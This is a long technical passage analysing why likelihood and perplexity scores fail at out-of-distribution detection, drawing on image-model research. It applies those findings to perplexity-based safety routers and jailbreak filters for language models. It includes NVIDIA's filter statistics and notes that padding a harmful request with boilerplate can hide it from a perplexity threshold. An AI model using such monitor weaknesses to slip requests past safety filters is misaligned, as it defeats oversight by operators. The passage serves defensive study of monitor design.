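The Glow results allow a rough version of this calculation. A Glow trained on house numbers needed 2.057 bits per dimension for new house-number images, while one trained on CIFAR-10 needed 2.389 for house-number images. Training on CIFAR-10 instead of house numbers therefore added about 0.33 bits per dimension. But the Glow trained on CIFAR-10 needed 3.464 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 images, 1.41 more than the house-number model needed for house numbers. This difference in complexity was more than four times the increase due to unfamiliarity. These figures are approximate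 because neither model fits its data perfectly.

The identity concerns averages, but a detector has to judge individual inputs. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to get from one to the other. Let μ be the average amount by which the log-likelihood of unfamiliar inputs exceeds that of familiar ones, and σ the standard deviation of that difference across randomly chosen pairs. The unfamiliar input then has the higher likelihood in at least 1 − σ²/μ² of pairs. If μ is five times σ, that is at least 96% of pairs, so a detector that flags low likelihood has an AUROC of at most 0.04, far worse than guessing.

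### The most likely input can be one that almost never occurs

Glow assigns its highest likelihoods to flat images, yet its samples look like its training pictures. A high-dimensional Gaussian shows how both can be true.

A standard Gaussian with 3,072 independent coordinates, one for each pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image, has its highest density at the centre, where every coordinate is zero. But most coordinates of a random sample differ somewhat from zero, and together these differences put the sample about √3072, or 55, from the centre. The standard deviation of that distance is only about 0.7, so nearly all samples lie in a thin shell. Halving the distance multiplies the density by about e¹¹⁵² but divides the volume of the enclosed ball by 2³⁰⁷², or about e²¹²⁹. Volume therefore shrinks far more than density grows, and samples almost never fall near the centre. The shell is an example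 of a typical set, a region that contains nearly all samples but can exclude the points of highest density.

Sequences of symbols have typical sets too. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, use the example of independent events with a 75% chance of success, like tosses of a coin biased towards heads. In 100 tosses, the single most likely sequence is all heads, which is about 850 billion times as likely as any particular sequence of 75 heads and 25 tails. But all heads comes up about once in three trillion attempts, while some sequence with exactly 75 heads comes up about 9% of the time, because there are so many such sequences.

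*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), a follow-up to the 2018 experiment by much the same team, proposed checking whether an input belongs to the model's typical set, not just whether its density is high. In practice, this flags unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) also starts from the mismatch between typical sets and high-density regions. On this view, a likelihood test can fail even if the model is sound.

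Zhang and colleagues object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice of which sequences count as normal. Replacing one sequence with 75 heads by the all-heads sequence would keep the set the same size and make it slightly more probable, but the removed sequence would now count as abnormal.

They also prove that any score computed from the true distribution has blind spots. For example, we could take sequences of 100 tosses of the coin and rearrange each one so that all the heads come first. Nobody would mistake the rearranged sequences for ordinary tosses, but each has exactly the same likelihood as before. Neither a likelihood threshold nor a test for unusually high or low values can therefore separate the two sources.

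### Estimation error and the habits of image models

Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to estimation error in the models. They argue that sampling from the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images would never produce a house number, so a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero and any positive density is an error. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem partly agree. They accept that if the two kinds of image do not overlap, the divergence under a perfect model is infinite, and no difference in entropy could outweigh it.

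A small error can make a model rank unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones, even if the model does very well on the usual measures. Suppose the true distribution consists of one million equally likely sequences, each with a probability of 10⁻⁶, and a model moves 1% of the probability onto 10,000 sequences that should never occur. Each impossible sequence now has a probability of 10⁻⁶, slightly more than the 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ left for each genuine one. The model still generates a genuine sequence 99% of the time, and its average surprisal on real data rises by only 0.01 nats. If the same 1% fell on just 100 impossible sequences, each would be about 100 times as likely as a genuine one.

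If estimation error is the cause, a different way of training should fix the ranking, and there is some evidence that it can. Zhang and colleagues trained a PixelCNN++ model (a later version of PixelCNN) to assign lower likelihoods to chosen unfamiliar images, and it still assigned high likelihoods to familiar ones. But this method requires knowing the unfamiliar images in advance, and the result shows only that a better model exists, not that ordinary training will produce it.

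Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, explain why ordinary training might settle on the wrong model. Many flows are built from layers that transform some of the pixels using the others. The likelihood is high when a layer can accurately predict the hidden pixels from the visible ones. If the pixels are hidden in a checkerboard pattern, each hidden pixel has visible neighbours, which usually have similar colours. A layer trained only on clothing can therefore use those neighbours to predict the hidden pixels of a handwritten digit. Large areas of one colour are especially easy to predict. When Kirichenko and colleagues hid half the image at a time, the layers learned another shortcut. Early layers stored information about one half of the image in the other half, and later layers used it.

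If this account is right, changing the architecture or the input should change the ranking, and both did. Adding a narrow layer to the prediction networks made it harder for them to copy local detail. A flow trained on clothing then gave digits much lower likelihoods than clothing. A flow trained on faces improved but still gave house numbers slightly higher likelihoods than faces. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained flows on embeddings from an image classifier, which reflect what a picture shows more than its exact pixels. Flows trained on embeddings of faces or house numbers separated unfamiliar images almost perfectly. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the AUROC was 0.73, well above chance but far from reliable. The embeddings still had 1,792 dimensions, so high dimensionality alone cannot explain the failure on pixels.

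Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, point to another design choice. Flows and VAEs usually map all images to a single Gaussian, although the images may form separate clusters, such as trousers and sneakers. Joining the clusters can create regions of high density between them that contain no real data. Using two Gaussians instead of one sharply lowered the likelihood of handwritten digits under models trained on trousers and sneakers. However, single-Gaussian models trained on only trousers or only sneakers still gave digits high likelihoods, so mismatched clusters cannot be the whole explanation.

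### Density depends on how the data is represented

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a perfectly estimated density would not reliably identify anomalies. For continuous data, density is probability per unit of volume, so it depends on the coordinates. If point A has a density of 2 and point B a density of 0.5, stretching the axis tenfold around A but not around B lowers A's density to 0.2, below B's. The stretch is reversible, so it loses no information about the data, but a density threshold set between the two values would now flag A as anomalous instead of B.

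If a reversible function f changes the coordinates, the new density at f(x) is the old density at x divided by how much f stretches volume at x. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable f can produce almost any ranking of points by density. For data with at least two dimensions, f can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Such deliberate tampering is rare, but the coordinates set by cameras and image formats were not chosen with anomaly detection in mind.

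Zhang and colleagues reply that a density of zero stays zero in any coordinates, so a perfect model could still recognise an impossible input. Le Lan and Dinh think this relies too heavily on the two kinds of image never overlapping, because adding even a little Gaussian noise to the images would give every image some positive density. Nobody can settle the matter by observation, because it concerns the true distribution rather than any finite collection of images.

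### A geometric account and a test using noise

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) connect simplicity to volume in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. Natural images occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel values, and simpler images can vary in fewer directions. They picture familiar data as a thin sheet and simpler, unfamiliar data as an even thinner thread. Suppose the model places only 0.1% of its probability on the thread. If both shapes have a width of 1 in their long directions and a thickness of 0.0001 in the others, the thread's peak density is still about ten times the sheet's, because its probability is concentrated in a much smaller volume. The model would almost never generate a sample from the thread, even though the density is highest there.

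This explanation predicts failures only when the unfamiliar data is simpler than the training data. One remedy it suggests is to estimate the local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the model's density allows an input to vary. The detector flags an input if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its dimension is low. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.063 to 0.936, but for celebrity faces only from 0.391 to 0.655. For a flow trained on house numbers, the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 stayed at 0.987. These scores use the best combinations of two thresholds for each dataset, which an operator with no unfamiliar examples could not be sure of finding.

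Kamkari and colleagues reject poor model fit as the main cause. They found that a flow trained on images of clothing gave images of digits higher likelihoods than it gave its own samples, which a model fits perfectly by definition. Still, they agree with Zhang and colleagues that the model's density is wrong in small regions outside the real data. The two groups disagree mainly about whether to call such a model a bad fit.

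Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested the entropy account by changing the entropy directly. They added Gaussian noise to house-number images but not to CIFAR-10 images. As the noise grew, the AUROC rose steadily from very low values and was close to 1 once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01. This is good evidence that low entropy contributes to the failure, although the experiment required knowing in advance which images were unfamiliar.

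To avoid that requirement, Kim and Yoon built a method called Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM). It has three steps:

1. A pretrained image classifier converts the test image into an embedding, and SPEM finds its highest cosine similarity, λ, to the stored embeddings of familiar images.
2. SPEM adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 × (1 − λ), so less familiar images receive more noise.
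3. A flow scores the noisy image, and a low likelihood marks it as unfamiliar.

| Score | AUROC, CIFAR-10 against house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-10 against celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | 0.0256 | 0.6346 |
| SPEM | 0.9915 | 0.9830 |
| SPEM with the image removed, leaving only noise | 0.9942 | 0.9876 |
| Similarity λ alone | 0.9954 | 0.9894 |

SPEM corrected the ranking, but the flow may have contributed little. Similarity alone did at least as well on nine of the ten dataset pairs in the main comparison. The method also worked when the flow received only noise, with no image, and similarity set the strength of the noise. In that test, the information about familiarity must have come from the embedding.

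Likelihood did help when similarity was weak. Kim and Yoon replaced λ with artificial values that alone gave an AUROC of only about 0.76. SPEM then reached 0.78 to 0.82 on three pairs with house numbers as the familiar data. Raw likelihood already works almost perfectly on those pairs, so the test doesn't show whether likelihood could add anything where it fails.

### What carries over to text

Language models assign probabilities to discrete tokens, not densities to points in a continuous space. The table shows how this difference affects each explanation. Its conclusions about local patterns, clusters and geometry are inferences from how the models work, not experimental results.

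| Explanation | Does it apply to token probabilities? |
|---|---|
| Entropy | Yes. The identity holds for discrete and continuous data. |
| Typical set | Yes. A sequence can be the most likely one and still almost never occur. |
| Estimation error | Yes. Misplaced probability can raise a small group of texts above genuine ones. |
| Local patterns | By analogy only. Common phrases and grammar may make words predictable whatever the request is. |
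| Mismatched clusters | Not directly. An ordinary language model does not map text to a Gaussian cloud. |
| Change of coordinates | Not directly. Renaming tokens cannot change their probabilities. |
| Geometry | Not directly. Discrete text has no continuous directions to count, though low entropy plays a similar role. |

Le Lan and Dinh say that their coordinate argument does not apply directly to discrete inputs. They add that arbitrary choices, such as how a tokeniser divides text or whether a system treats two similar words as the same, can have a similar effect. This objection is weaker than the one for images, because no reversible relabelling can give a string of tokens an arbitrary probability.

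Models that output discrete probabilities can fail this way too. The PixelCNN that Nalisnick and colleagues tested predicted a categorical distribution over pixel values, so its scores were true probabilities, yet it still scored unfamiliar images as more likely. It is the model in their experiment closest in design to a language model, so the same kind of failure is plausible for text, but the experiment does not show how often real prompts trigger it.

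For a router, the entropy identity has two consequences. Suppose a service's ordinary prompts average 5 bits per token, and someone starts sending formulaic prompts of a kind the service has never received. If these have an entropy of 1 bit per token and a divergence of 2 bits, they average 3 bits. A threshold set in the upper tail of ordinary traffic would miss nearly all of them, however unfamiliar they were. (The figures are hypothetical, and they assume prompts of equal length.)

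The other consequence is that a strict threshold may keep raising false alarms about some users even if the reference model matches the distribution of their prompts exactly. Under any reference model, the average surprisal of a group of prompts is at least the group's own entropy. If users write in unusually varied ways or paste in unpredictable data, that entropy is high, and a better model can't lower their average surprisal below it.

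Overlap between distributions is harder to rule out for prompts than for images. Zhang and colleagues could reasonably assume that a collection of animal and vehicle images would never produce a house number. A router's operator cannot make a similar assumption, because a user could type almost any prompt, and people with different intentions can type the same one. Zhang and colleagues show that when distributions overlap, no detector can be perfect, and a better model can be a worse detector. In one experiment, they treated a trained Glow model as the true source of familiar images and used celebrity faces as the unfamiliar ones. The true model had an AUROC of 0.96, while a less accurate copy of it reached 0.98. An operator therefore cannot assume that a reference model with lower perplexity on ordinary traffic will be better at detecting unusual prompts.

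A very broad reference model may make the problem worse. If it was trained on nearly every kind of text, its divergence from most groups of prompts should be small, including groups that are new to a particular service. Perplexity would then mostly measure how predictable a prompt is, and would depend very little on whether the service had received anything like it before. This is also an inference from the identity, but it suggests that a general-purpose language model could be poor at detecting what is unusual for one operator.

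## Correcting likelihood for length and complexity

If likelihood depends on both how unfamiliar and how complex an input is, one fix is to measure complexity separately and subtract it. This often works for images, where researchers have measured complexity with either a file compressor or a second generative model. Prompts are harder to correct because they are short and their length, format and language all affect their scores.

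### Subtracting the compressed size

In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) first tested whether complexity alone could change likelihood scores. They generated images of random noise, averaged the pixels over blocks of increasing size, and enlarged the results to the original dimensions. Larger blocks made the image simpler, until only a flat colour remained. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles gave each simpler version a higher likelihood, although none looked more like the training images.

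The ideal measure of an image's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. This can't be computed, but a lossless compressor gives an upper bound. Serrà and colleagues compressed images from 12 collections with PNG, JPEG2000 and FLIF, and divided each compressed size by the number of pixel values. The correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood ranged from −0.90 to −0.96 for models trained on CIFAR-10, and from −0.75 to −0.78 for models trained on images of clothing. Compressed size alone was about as bad at detecting images of house numbers (AUROC 0.077) as likelihood under a CIFAR-10 model (0.083).

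Their corrected score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

where L(x) is the compressed size and both terms are in bits per pixel value. A high S marks an input as unfamiliar. Suppose a simple, unfamiliar image needs 1.2 bits per value under the model and 0.9 under the compressor, while a familiar photograph needs 2.2 and 2.8. The unfamiliar image has the higher likelihood, but its S is 0.3 and the photograph's is −0.6, so S ranks them correctly. (These figures are hypothetical.)

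S is also a likelihood ratio. A compressor that stores an input in b bits implicitly assigns it a probability of 2⁻ᵇ, so S compares the trained model with a universal model that is not specialised to any subject matter. S is positive when the compressor encodes the input in fewer bits than the trained model does.

The table gives AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, with FLIF as the compressor.

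| Unfamiliar images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, S | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| TinyImageNet (varied photos) | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-100 (varied photos) | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |

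The correction works least well when the unfamiliar images resemble the familiar ones. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet contain small colour photographs much like those in CIFAR-10, including some of the same kinds of animal and vehicle, so part of the "unfamiliar" data is arguably familiar. With PixelCNN++, S scored near chance on CIFAR-100 and did worse than plain likelihood on TinyImageNet. Glow's higher score of 0.736 on CIFAR-100 overstates how well S detects unfamiliar subjects. Serrà and colleagues compared each test collection with the model's training images, and new CIFAR-10 images scored 0.618, whereas a perfect detector of unfamiliar subjects would give 0.5.

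The entropy identity explains the pattern. Because average surprisal is entropy plus divergence, subtracting the average compressed size leaves

average S = divergence − (average compressed size − entropy)

With a perfectly efficient compressor, the bracket would be zero and S would measure divergence alone. Photographs similar to the training data have a small divergence, so removing the effect of complexity leaves little to detect. Real compressors waste some bits, and the amount varies with the kind of input, which adds error to S. For a Glow model trained on images of clothing, the AUROC for detecting handwritten digits was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493, about chance, with JPEG2000.

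### Dividing by a background model

A second generative model can take the compressor's place. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat each input as a mixture of background, such as the black area around a handwritten digit, and meaningful content, such as the digit itself. If the two parts are independent, the likelihood is the product of a background term and a content term. They divide the likelihood under a model of the familiar data by the likelihood under a background model:

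log p(x) − log p_background(x)

The background cancels if both models predict it equally well. The remainder is useful if the main model also predicts familiar content better than the background model does. To get such a background model, Ren and colleagues trained a copy of the main model on data in which they had replaced randomly chosen pixels or letters, usually 10% to 20% of them. This destroys much of the content but preserves overall statistics such as how common each letter is.

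The method raised the AUROC for detecting images of digits with a model trained on images of clothing from 0.089 to 0.994, and for detecting house numbers with a model trained on CIFAR-10 from 0.095 to about 0.93. Ren and colleagues also tested it on DNA, which is closer to text because a DNA sequence is a string of discrete symbols. They trained a model on 250-letter fragments from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016. Plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.626. It depended heavily on the share of Gs and Cs in a fragment, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across groups of bacteria, so a new species could get a high likelihood just because of its mix of letters.

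Dividing by the background model's likelihood made the score roughly independent of that mix but raised the AUROC only to 0.755. At a threshold that caught 80% of positive cases, the false-positive rate fell from 66% to 47%, still far too high for most uses. Removing a confound thus helped with DNA, as it had with photographs, but bacteria closely related to the familiar ones remained hard to detect. Detection was generally easier for more distant relatives.

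The method also needed some unfamiliar data for tuning. Ren and colleagues used bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 to choose the amount of damage, although they report that simulated unfamiliar data can be used instead. Serrà and colleagues' score needs no tuning beyond the choice of model and compressor.

For prompts, it is difficult to decide what counts as background. Ren and colleagues suggest that text combines frequent function words with words that carry meaning. But "Help me get into my account" and "Help me get into her account" differ by one very common word, and only the second suggests a break-in. A background model that cancelled pronouns would discard this difference. Randomly replacing words is also a problem, because it damages both the grammar and format that a router should cancel and the request that it should keep. These objections follow from how the method works,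 and Ren and colleagues did not test it on text.

### Testing for typicality

A typicality test keeps the original likelihood but changes the decision rule. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* describes a test that averages the negative log-likelihoods of a batch of inputs and compares that average with the model's entropy, which the researchers estimated from the training data. The test flags the whole batch if the average is above or below the entropy by more than a threshold. The researchers set the threshold by repeatedly drawing batches of the same size from held-out familiar data and choosing a distance that about 99% of them did not exceed.

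The test works well on batches of ten but not on pairs. It flagged all batches of ten house numbers under a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, but only 42% of pairs. For digits under a Glow trained on clothing, it flagged all batches of ten but only 14% of pairs. (Serrà and colleagues' comparison table wrongly lists 0.42 and 0.14 as AUROCs, which makes the test look worse than guessing.) Larger batches do not always help. The test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. For a Glow trained on celebrity faces, the likelihoods of faces and CIFAR images peaked at nearly the same value, and no threshold could reliably separate them.

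A router usually has to classify prompts one at a time. Serrà and colleagues tried a two-sided test on single images, scoring each by its distance from the average log-likelihood. With Glow, this raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.083 to 0.845 but lowered it for celebrity faces from 0.621 to 0.458. Pooling prompts from different users would not help, because one dangerous request could go undetected among nine ordinary ones. A router might pool the messages of one conversation or the tokens of one long prompt, but these are not independent, so it could not set thresholds as if they were.

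### What else moves a prompt's score

Prompt length affects both common forms of the score. A threshold on the total negative log-likelihood mostly selects long prompts. Averaging per token, as perplexity does, avoids that but tends to give short prompts higher scores. The opening words of a prompt are hard to predict because little text precedes them, and they make up more of the average in a short prompt.

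Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, measured how perplexity varies with length in 2,786 texts from well-reviewed Wikipedia articles, using the older model GPT-2. Perplexity varied widely for texts under 25 tokens, mostly between 100 and 1,000. It was lower for longer texts and fairly stable above 100 tokens. In one example, a 17-token sentence about Nero had a perplexity of 77, and the 10-token sentence after it had 188 when scored alone. Scored together, the two had 61, which puts the second sentence at roughly 40 with the first as context. The perplexity of a follow-up message could likewise depend on whether the router scores it alone or with the earlier messages.

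*One Size Does Not Fit All* (2024) found a similar weakness when using perplexity to recognise AI-written code. The AUROC was 0.88 for programs of more than 50 lines and 0.70 for those under 20 lines. A router could partly correct for length by comparing each prompt with ordinary prompts of about the same length. This would equalise false-alarm rates across lengths, but an average over ten tokens would be just as noisy as before.

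According to NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, one filter in the company's open-source guardrail software divides the length of the input by its perplexity and flags results above 89.79. It therefore flags long, predictable text, whereas an ordinary perplexity threshold flags unpredictable text. On the data NVIDIA used to set the threshold, the filter caught 31.19% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 7.44% of other prompts. Many of the false alarms were prompts written like system instructions, which are also long and fluent.

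Boilerplate lowers the average. When Wang and colleagues repeated the last ten tokens of each text once, mean perplexity fell from 412 to 36, and it fell in all but 2.4% of the texts. Very high values in a few texts inflate these means, but the direction is clear. A similar effect could hide a request inside a template. If 300 tokens of pasted legal text average 1 bit each and a 20-token request averages 6, the whole prompt averages about 1.3 bits, and the request barely affects it. (These bit counts are illustrative.)

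Source code can raise the score. Another of NVIDIA's filters flags high perplexity at the start or end of a prompt, and NVIDIA warns that it will raise significantly more false alarms on non-English text, including code. Mathematical or chemical notation may have a similar effect if the reference model has seen little of it. *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025) ranked 14 programming languages by perplexity and found Java, Go, C# and PHP the most predictable, and Shell, Perl, R, Ruby and C the least. A single threshold for code would therefore tend to flag shell commands more readily than Java classes.

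Tokenisers often split text in less common languages into more, smaller tokens, which changes the unit of measurement. Suppose a sentence takes 10 tokens at 4 bits each in English and 30 tokens at 2.5 bits each in Greek. The Greek version looks more predictable per token, but it needs 75 bits in total, compared with 40 for the English. Counting bits per character would remove the dependence on how the tokeniser splits the text, but not the effect of the model having seen less Greek in training.

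Scores that already include a correction can still fail in some languages. Binoculars, a method for recognising AI-written text, divides a text's log-perplexity by its cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to another. *DACTYL* (2025) explains that this division is meant to cancel the effect of an unusual prompt on the text a model writes. In a test across 18 languages, *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) found that Binoculars and the related Fast-DetectGPT mostly failed on non-Latin scripts and on languages with many accented letters, such as Czech and Polish. It attributes these failures to fragmented tokens and unstable probabilities. Its own method, which compares a text's perplexity with that of a shuffled copy, was much more robust with the same tokeniser. The shuffled copy provides a background in the right language and vocabulary, and the same idea might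 work for prompts.

No published study appears to give false-positive rates for prompt perplexity by language or for code. NVIDIA's warning gives no numbers, and published rates are usually averages over a whole dataset. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), for example, describes a perplexity filter set to flag 1% of harmless data, and treats even that as a high rate. An average can hide large differences between types of text. If 5% of traffic is code and the rest is prose, an overall rate of 1% could mean 0.2% on prose and about 16% on code.

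### A stack trace and a harmful request

A stack trace is the list of function calls a program prints when it crashes. Users often paste one into a chat to ask for help. The table compares a harmless stack trace with two short, fluent requests. The first score comes from a reference model trained on one service's past prompts, and the background score comes from a broader language model. The figures are illustrative.

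| Prompt | Tokens | Total bits | Bits per token | Perplexity | Background bits per token | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless stack trace | 200 | 1,300 | 6.5 | 91 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| Request for ransomware | 20 | 70 | 3.5 | 11 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| Request for a backup script | 20 | 70 | 3.5 | 11 | 3.3 | 0.2 |

With a threshold of 6 bits per token, the uncorrected score flags the stack trace and passes the ransomware request. The corrected score subtracts the background, and with a threshold of 0.5 it passes all three prompts. The correction removes the false alarm but still misses the harmful request. On a service whose users never mention ransomware, the request might score 0.8 and be flagged, but the harmless question "How do I recover from ransomware?" might be flagged too.

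A file compressor would be a poor substitute for the background model here. Programs such as gzip save space mainly by finding repetition within the file, and a short request contains almost none. An 80-character request may take about 8 bits per character, or 640 bits, compared with only 70 under a language model. S is then (70 − 640) / 20, or −28.5 bits per token. If the stack trace compresses to 2,400 bits because it repeats the same class names, its S is (1,300 − 2,400) / 200, or −5.5. The stack trace again looks far more unfamiliar than the ransomware request, mostly because it contains more repetition. Serrà and colleagues' images each had 3,072 pixel values, so their compressors had much more data in which to find repetition.

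A language model avoids this problem because it has learned common patterns before it reads the prompt, but the corrected score then depends on what it has learned. If the background model had trained mostly on prose and needed 8 bits per token for the stack trace, the corrected score would be −1.5, and the trace would look exceptionally familiar. If it had trained mostly on code and needed 2.5 bits, the score would be 4, well above the threshold. If the background and reference models had learned nearly the same things, every prompt would score close to zero. An operator would have to check the choice of background model separately for each format and language its users write in.

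### Restoring the missing denominator in text

The best evidence on text comes from efforts to detect AI-written prose. These detectors treat low perplexity as suspicious, because language models tend to write predictable text. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, argues that this penalises people who write formally. The ideal test would compare two likelihoods:

p(text | AI) / p(text | human)

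A score based on perplexity alone approximates the numerator of the likelihood ratio, which is the text's likelihood under a language model, but leaves out the denominator, which is its likelihood under a model of human writing. Polished human prose is likely under both models, so it looks machine-made when only the first is measured.

Smirnov measured how often each score rates a formal human text as more machine-like than an informal one, where 0.5 means no bias. The result was 0.675 for plain log-likelihood and 0.907 for a score based on each word's rank among the model's predictions. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which normalise the likelihood, had results of 0.454 and 0.328, so they did not over-flag formal writers.

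To test the explanation, Smirnov restored the denominator in steps, from plain likelihood to a fully normalised score. The bias towards flagging formal writers fell from 0.78 to 0.51, and the trend held with three sizes of GPT-2. In a separate check, Smirnov trained a language model on human writing and used its likelihood as the denominator. With the best weighting, the AUROC rose from 0.838 to 0.992 for telling AI text from newspaper articles, and from 0.805 to 0.907 for telling it from student essays.

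According to Smirnov, the fully normalised score is the fairest to formal writers but the worst at detecting text from AI models that are new to the detector. Across 56 deployed detectors, fairness to formal writers and performance on unfamiliar generators had a rank correlation of −0.85. The text's predictability was the signal that still worked on new generators, but it also caused the false alarms about formal writers. A safety router that used raw unfamiliarity to detect new kinds of attack could face a similar trade-off, though nobody has measured this for prompts.

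In Smirnov's Chinese data, the average negative log-likelihood was 2.76 for formal Wikipedia text and 3.30 for informal human writing. This suggests that a router that treats high perplexity as a warning would tend to flag people who write informally. AI-text detectors have the reverse problem, since they tend to wrongly flag text with low perplexity.

The same study comes closest to reporting false-alarm rates by language and for code, although it tested trained classifiers rather than perplexity scores. The Chinese detector wrongly flagged 14.5% of formal human texts and 1.8% of informal ones. A Python detector flagged conventional human-written functions about 1.9 to 2.5 times as often as unusual ones of the same length. In both cases, perplexity under an outside model explained almost none of the difference. Matching the Chinese texts on this perplexity removed only 0.7% of the gap, whereas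 matching them on the detector's own internal measure of predictability removed 88.5%. Correcting a router's perplexity score would therefore not necessarily correct a trained classifier used alongside it.

### Intent is in neither term

A likelihood ratio only measures differences between the two sources it compares. Smirnov's ratio compares AI with human writing, so it gives evidence about authorship. A ratio between one service's traffic and general text gives evidence about novelty. Evidence about which safety behaviour a prompt needs would have to come from behaviour models, which require labelled examples.

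Even those models could not distinguish a locksmith from a burglar if both typed the same question about opening a lock without a key. Subtracting a compressed size or a background likelihood would not help, because both depend only on the question's wording. A router would need context from outside the question, such as the user's answer to a clarifying question.

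## What perplexity can and cannot separate in text

Perplexity depends heavily on a text's style, genre and format, and much less on what the text asks for. This makes it a poor signal for a safety router, whose decision depends mostly on the request. Experiments on classifying, summarising and translating text show which changes perplexity can detect. They also suggest why two prompts that differ by one word can have nearly the same perplexity but need different handling.

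### Background shift and semantic shift

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides the features of a text into two groups. Semantic features help predict the label in a given classification task, while background features are equally common under every label. When classifying reviews as positive or negative, "best" is semantic and "movie" is background, so moving from film reviews to book reviews is a background shift. An example of a semantic shift is a flight-booking system receiving a request for meal vouchers, which belongs to no class the system has learned.

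An unusual background lowers a text's likelihood however ordinary the semantic part is. A classifier behaves differently. If the two groups are independent, the probability it gives to a label is proportional to

p(semantic | label) × p(label)

The likelihood of the background is the same for every label, so it cancels when labels are compared. In a safety router, the labels are the safety behaviours, and much of a prompt's language, length and format would count as background. This application to routing is an inference, and the background is only approximately independent of the label, since people in crisis may write in a characteristic style.

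Arora and colleagues compared two detectors on 14 pairs of English datasets. For the first, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on the familiar texts and used its perplexity. For the second, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model of similar size, to classify the familiar texts, and treated low confidence in its top label as a sign of unfamiliarity. They also tested both detectors on texts that other researchers had designed to be difficult. The table shows some of the AUROCs.

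| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Shift | Perplexity | Classifier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | Reviews of businesses | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| Long film reviews | Reviews of businesses | Background | 0.779 | 0.671 |
| News on five topics | News on 36 other topics | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Encyclopedia entries of four types | Entries of ten other types | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |
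| Long film reviews | Film reviews edited to reverse the opinion | Semantic | 0.535 | 0.637 |
| Sentence pairs | Pairs that differ by an antonym | Semantic | 0.045 | 0.553 |

Perplexity had a higher AUROC than classifier confidence on 11 of the 12 background pairs, averaging 0.88 against 0.67. Classifier confidence did better on both of the main semantic pairs, although two pairs are weak evidence for a general rule.

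Some of perplexity's best results came from shifts that barely affected accuracy. A classifier trained on short film reviews was 93.8% accurate on new film reviews and 94.4% accurate on business reviews. Perplexity separated the two sets almost perfectly, though the business reviews needed no special treatment. A router using such a score would send many ordinary prompts to a stricter model because of how they were written. In other cases, perplexity detected shifts that did reduce accuracy. When a classifier trained on sentence pairs from one domain was tested on pairs from another, its accuracy fell from 90.1% to 67.5%, and perplexity detected the new set with an AUROC of 0.946.

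In a controlled test, Arora and colleagues took short film reviews from the same source and attached unrelated passages to them, using Wikipedia text for the familiar set and online comments for the unfamiliar one. Perplexity separated the sets better as the passages grew from 25 to 200 words. Documents that users paste into their prompts could likewise dominate a router's score.

The edited reviews are the closest of these tests to a safety decision. Crowd workers reversed the opinion in film reviews with as few changes as they could, and perplexity was barely better than guessing at detecting the edited versions. It did far worse on the antonym pairs, where an AUROC of 0.045 means that the unfamiliar text had the lower perplexity in more than 95% of comparisons. The second sentence in each pair repeats most of the first, so it is easy to predict, but the one changed word makes the two sentences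 contradict each other.

### Text from other sources

Text from a new source can have lower perplexity than text from the source a model was trained on. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) trained a summariser on BBC news and tested it on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Perplexity was lower on these articles than on new BBC articles, and using it to detect them gave an AUROC of 0.424, which is worse than guessing. The AUROC was 0.665 for articles from a collection of 38 news publications and 0.909 for informal stories from Reddit, so perplexity detected new text better when the genre changed as well as the publisher.

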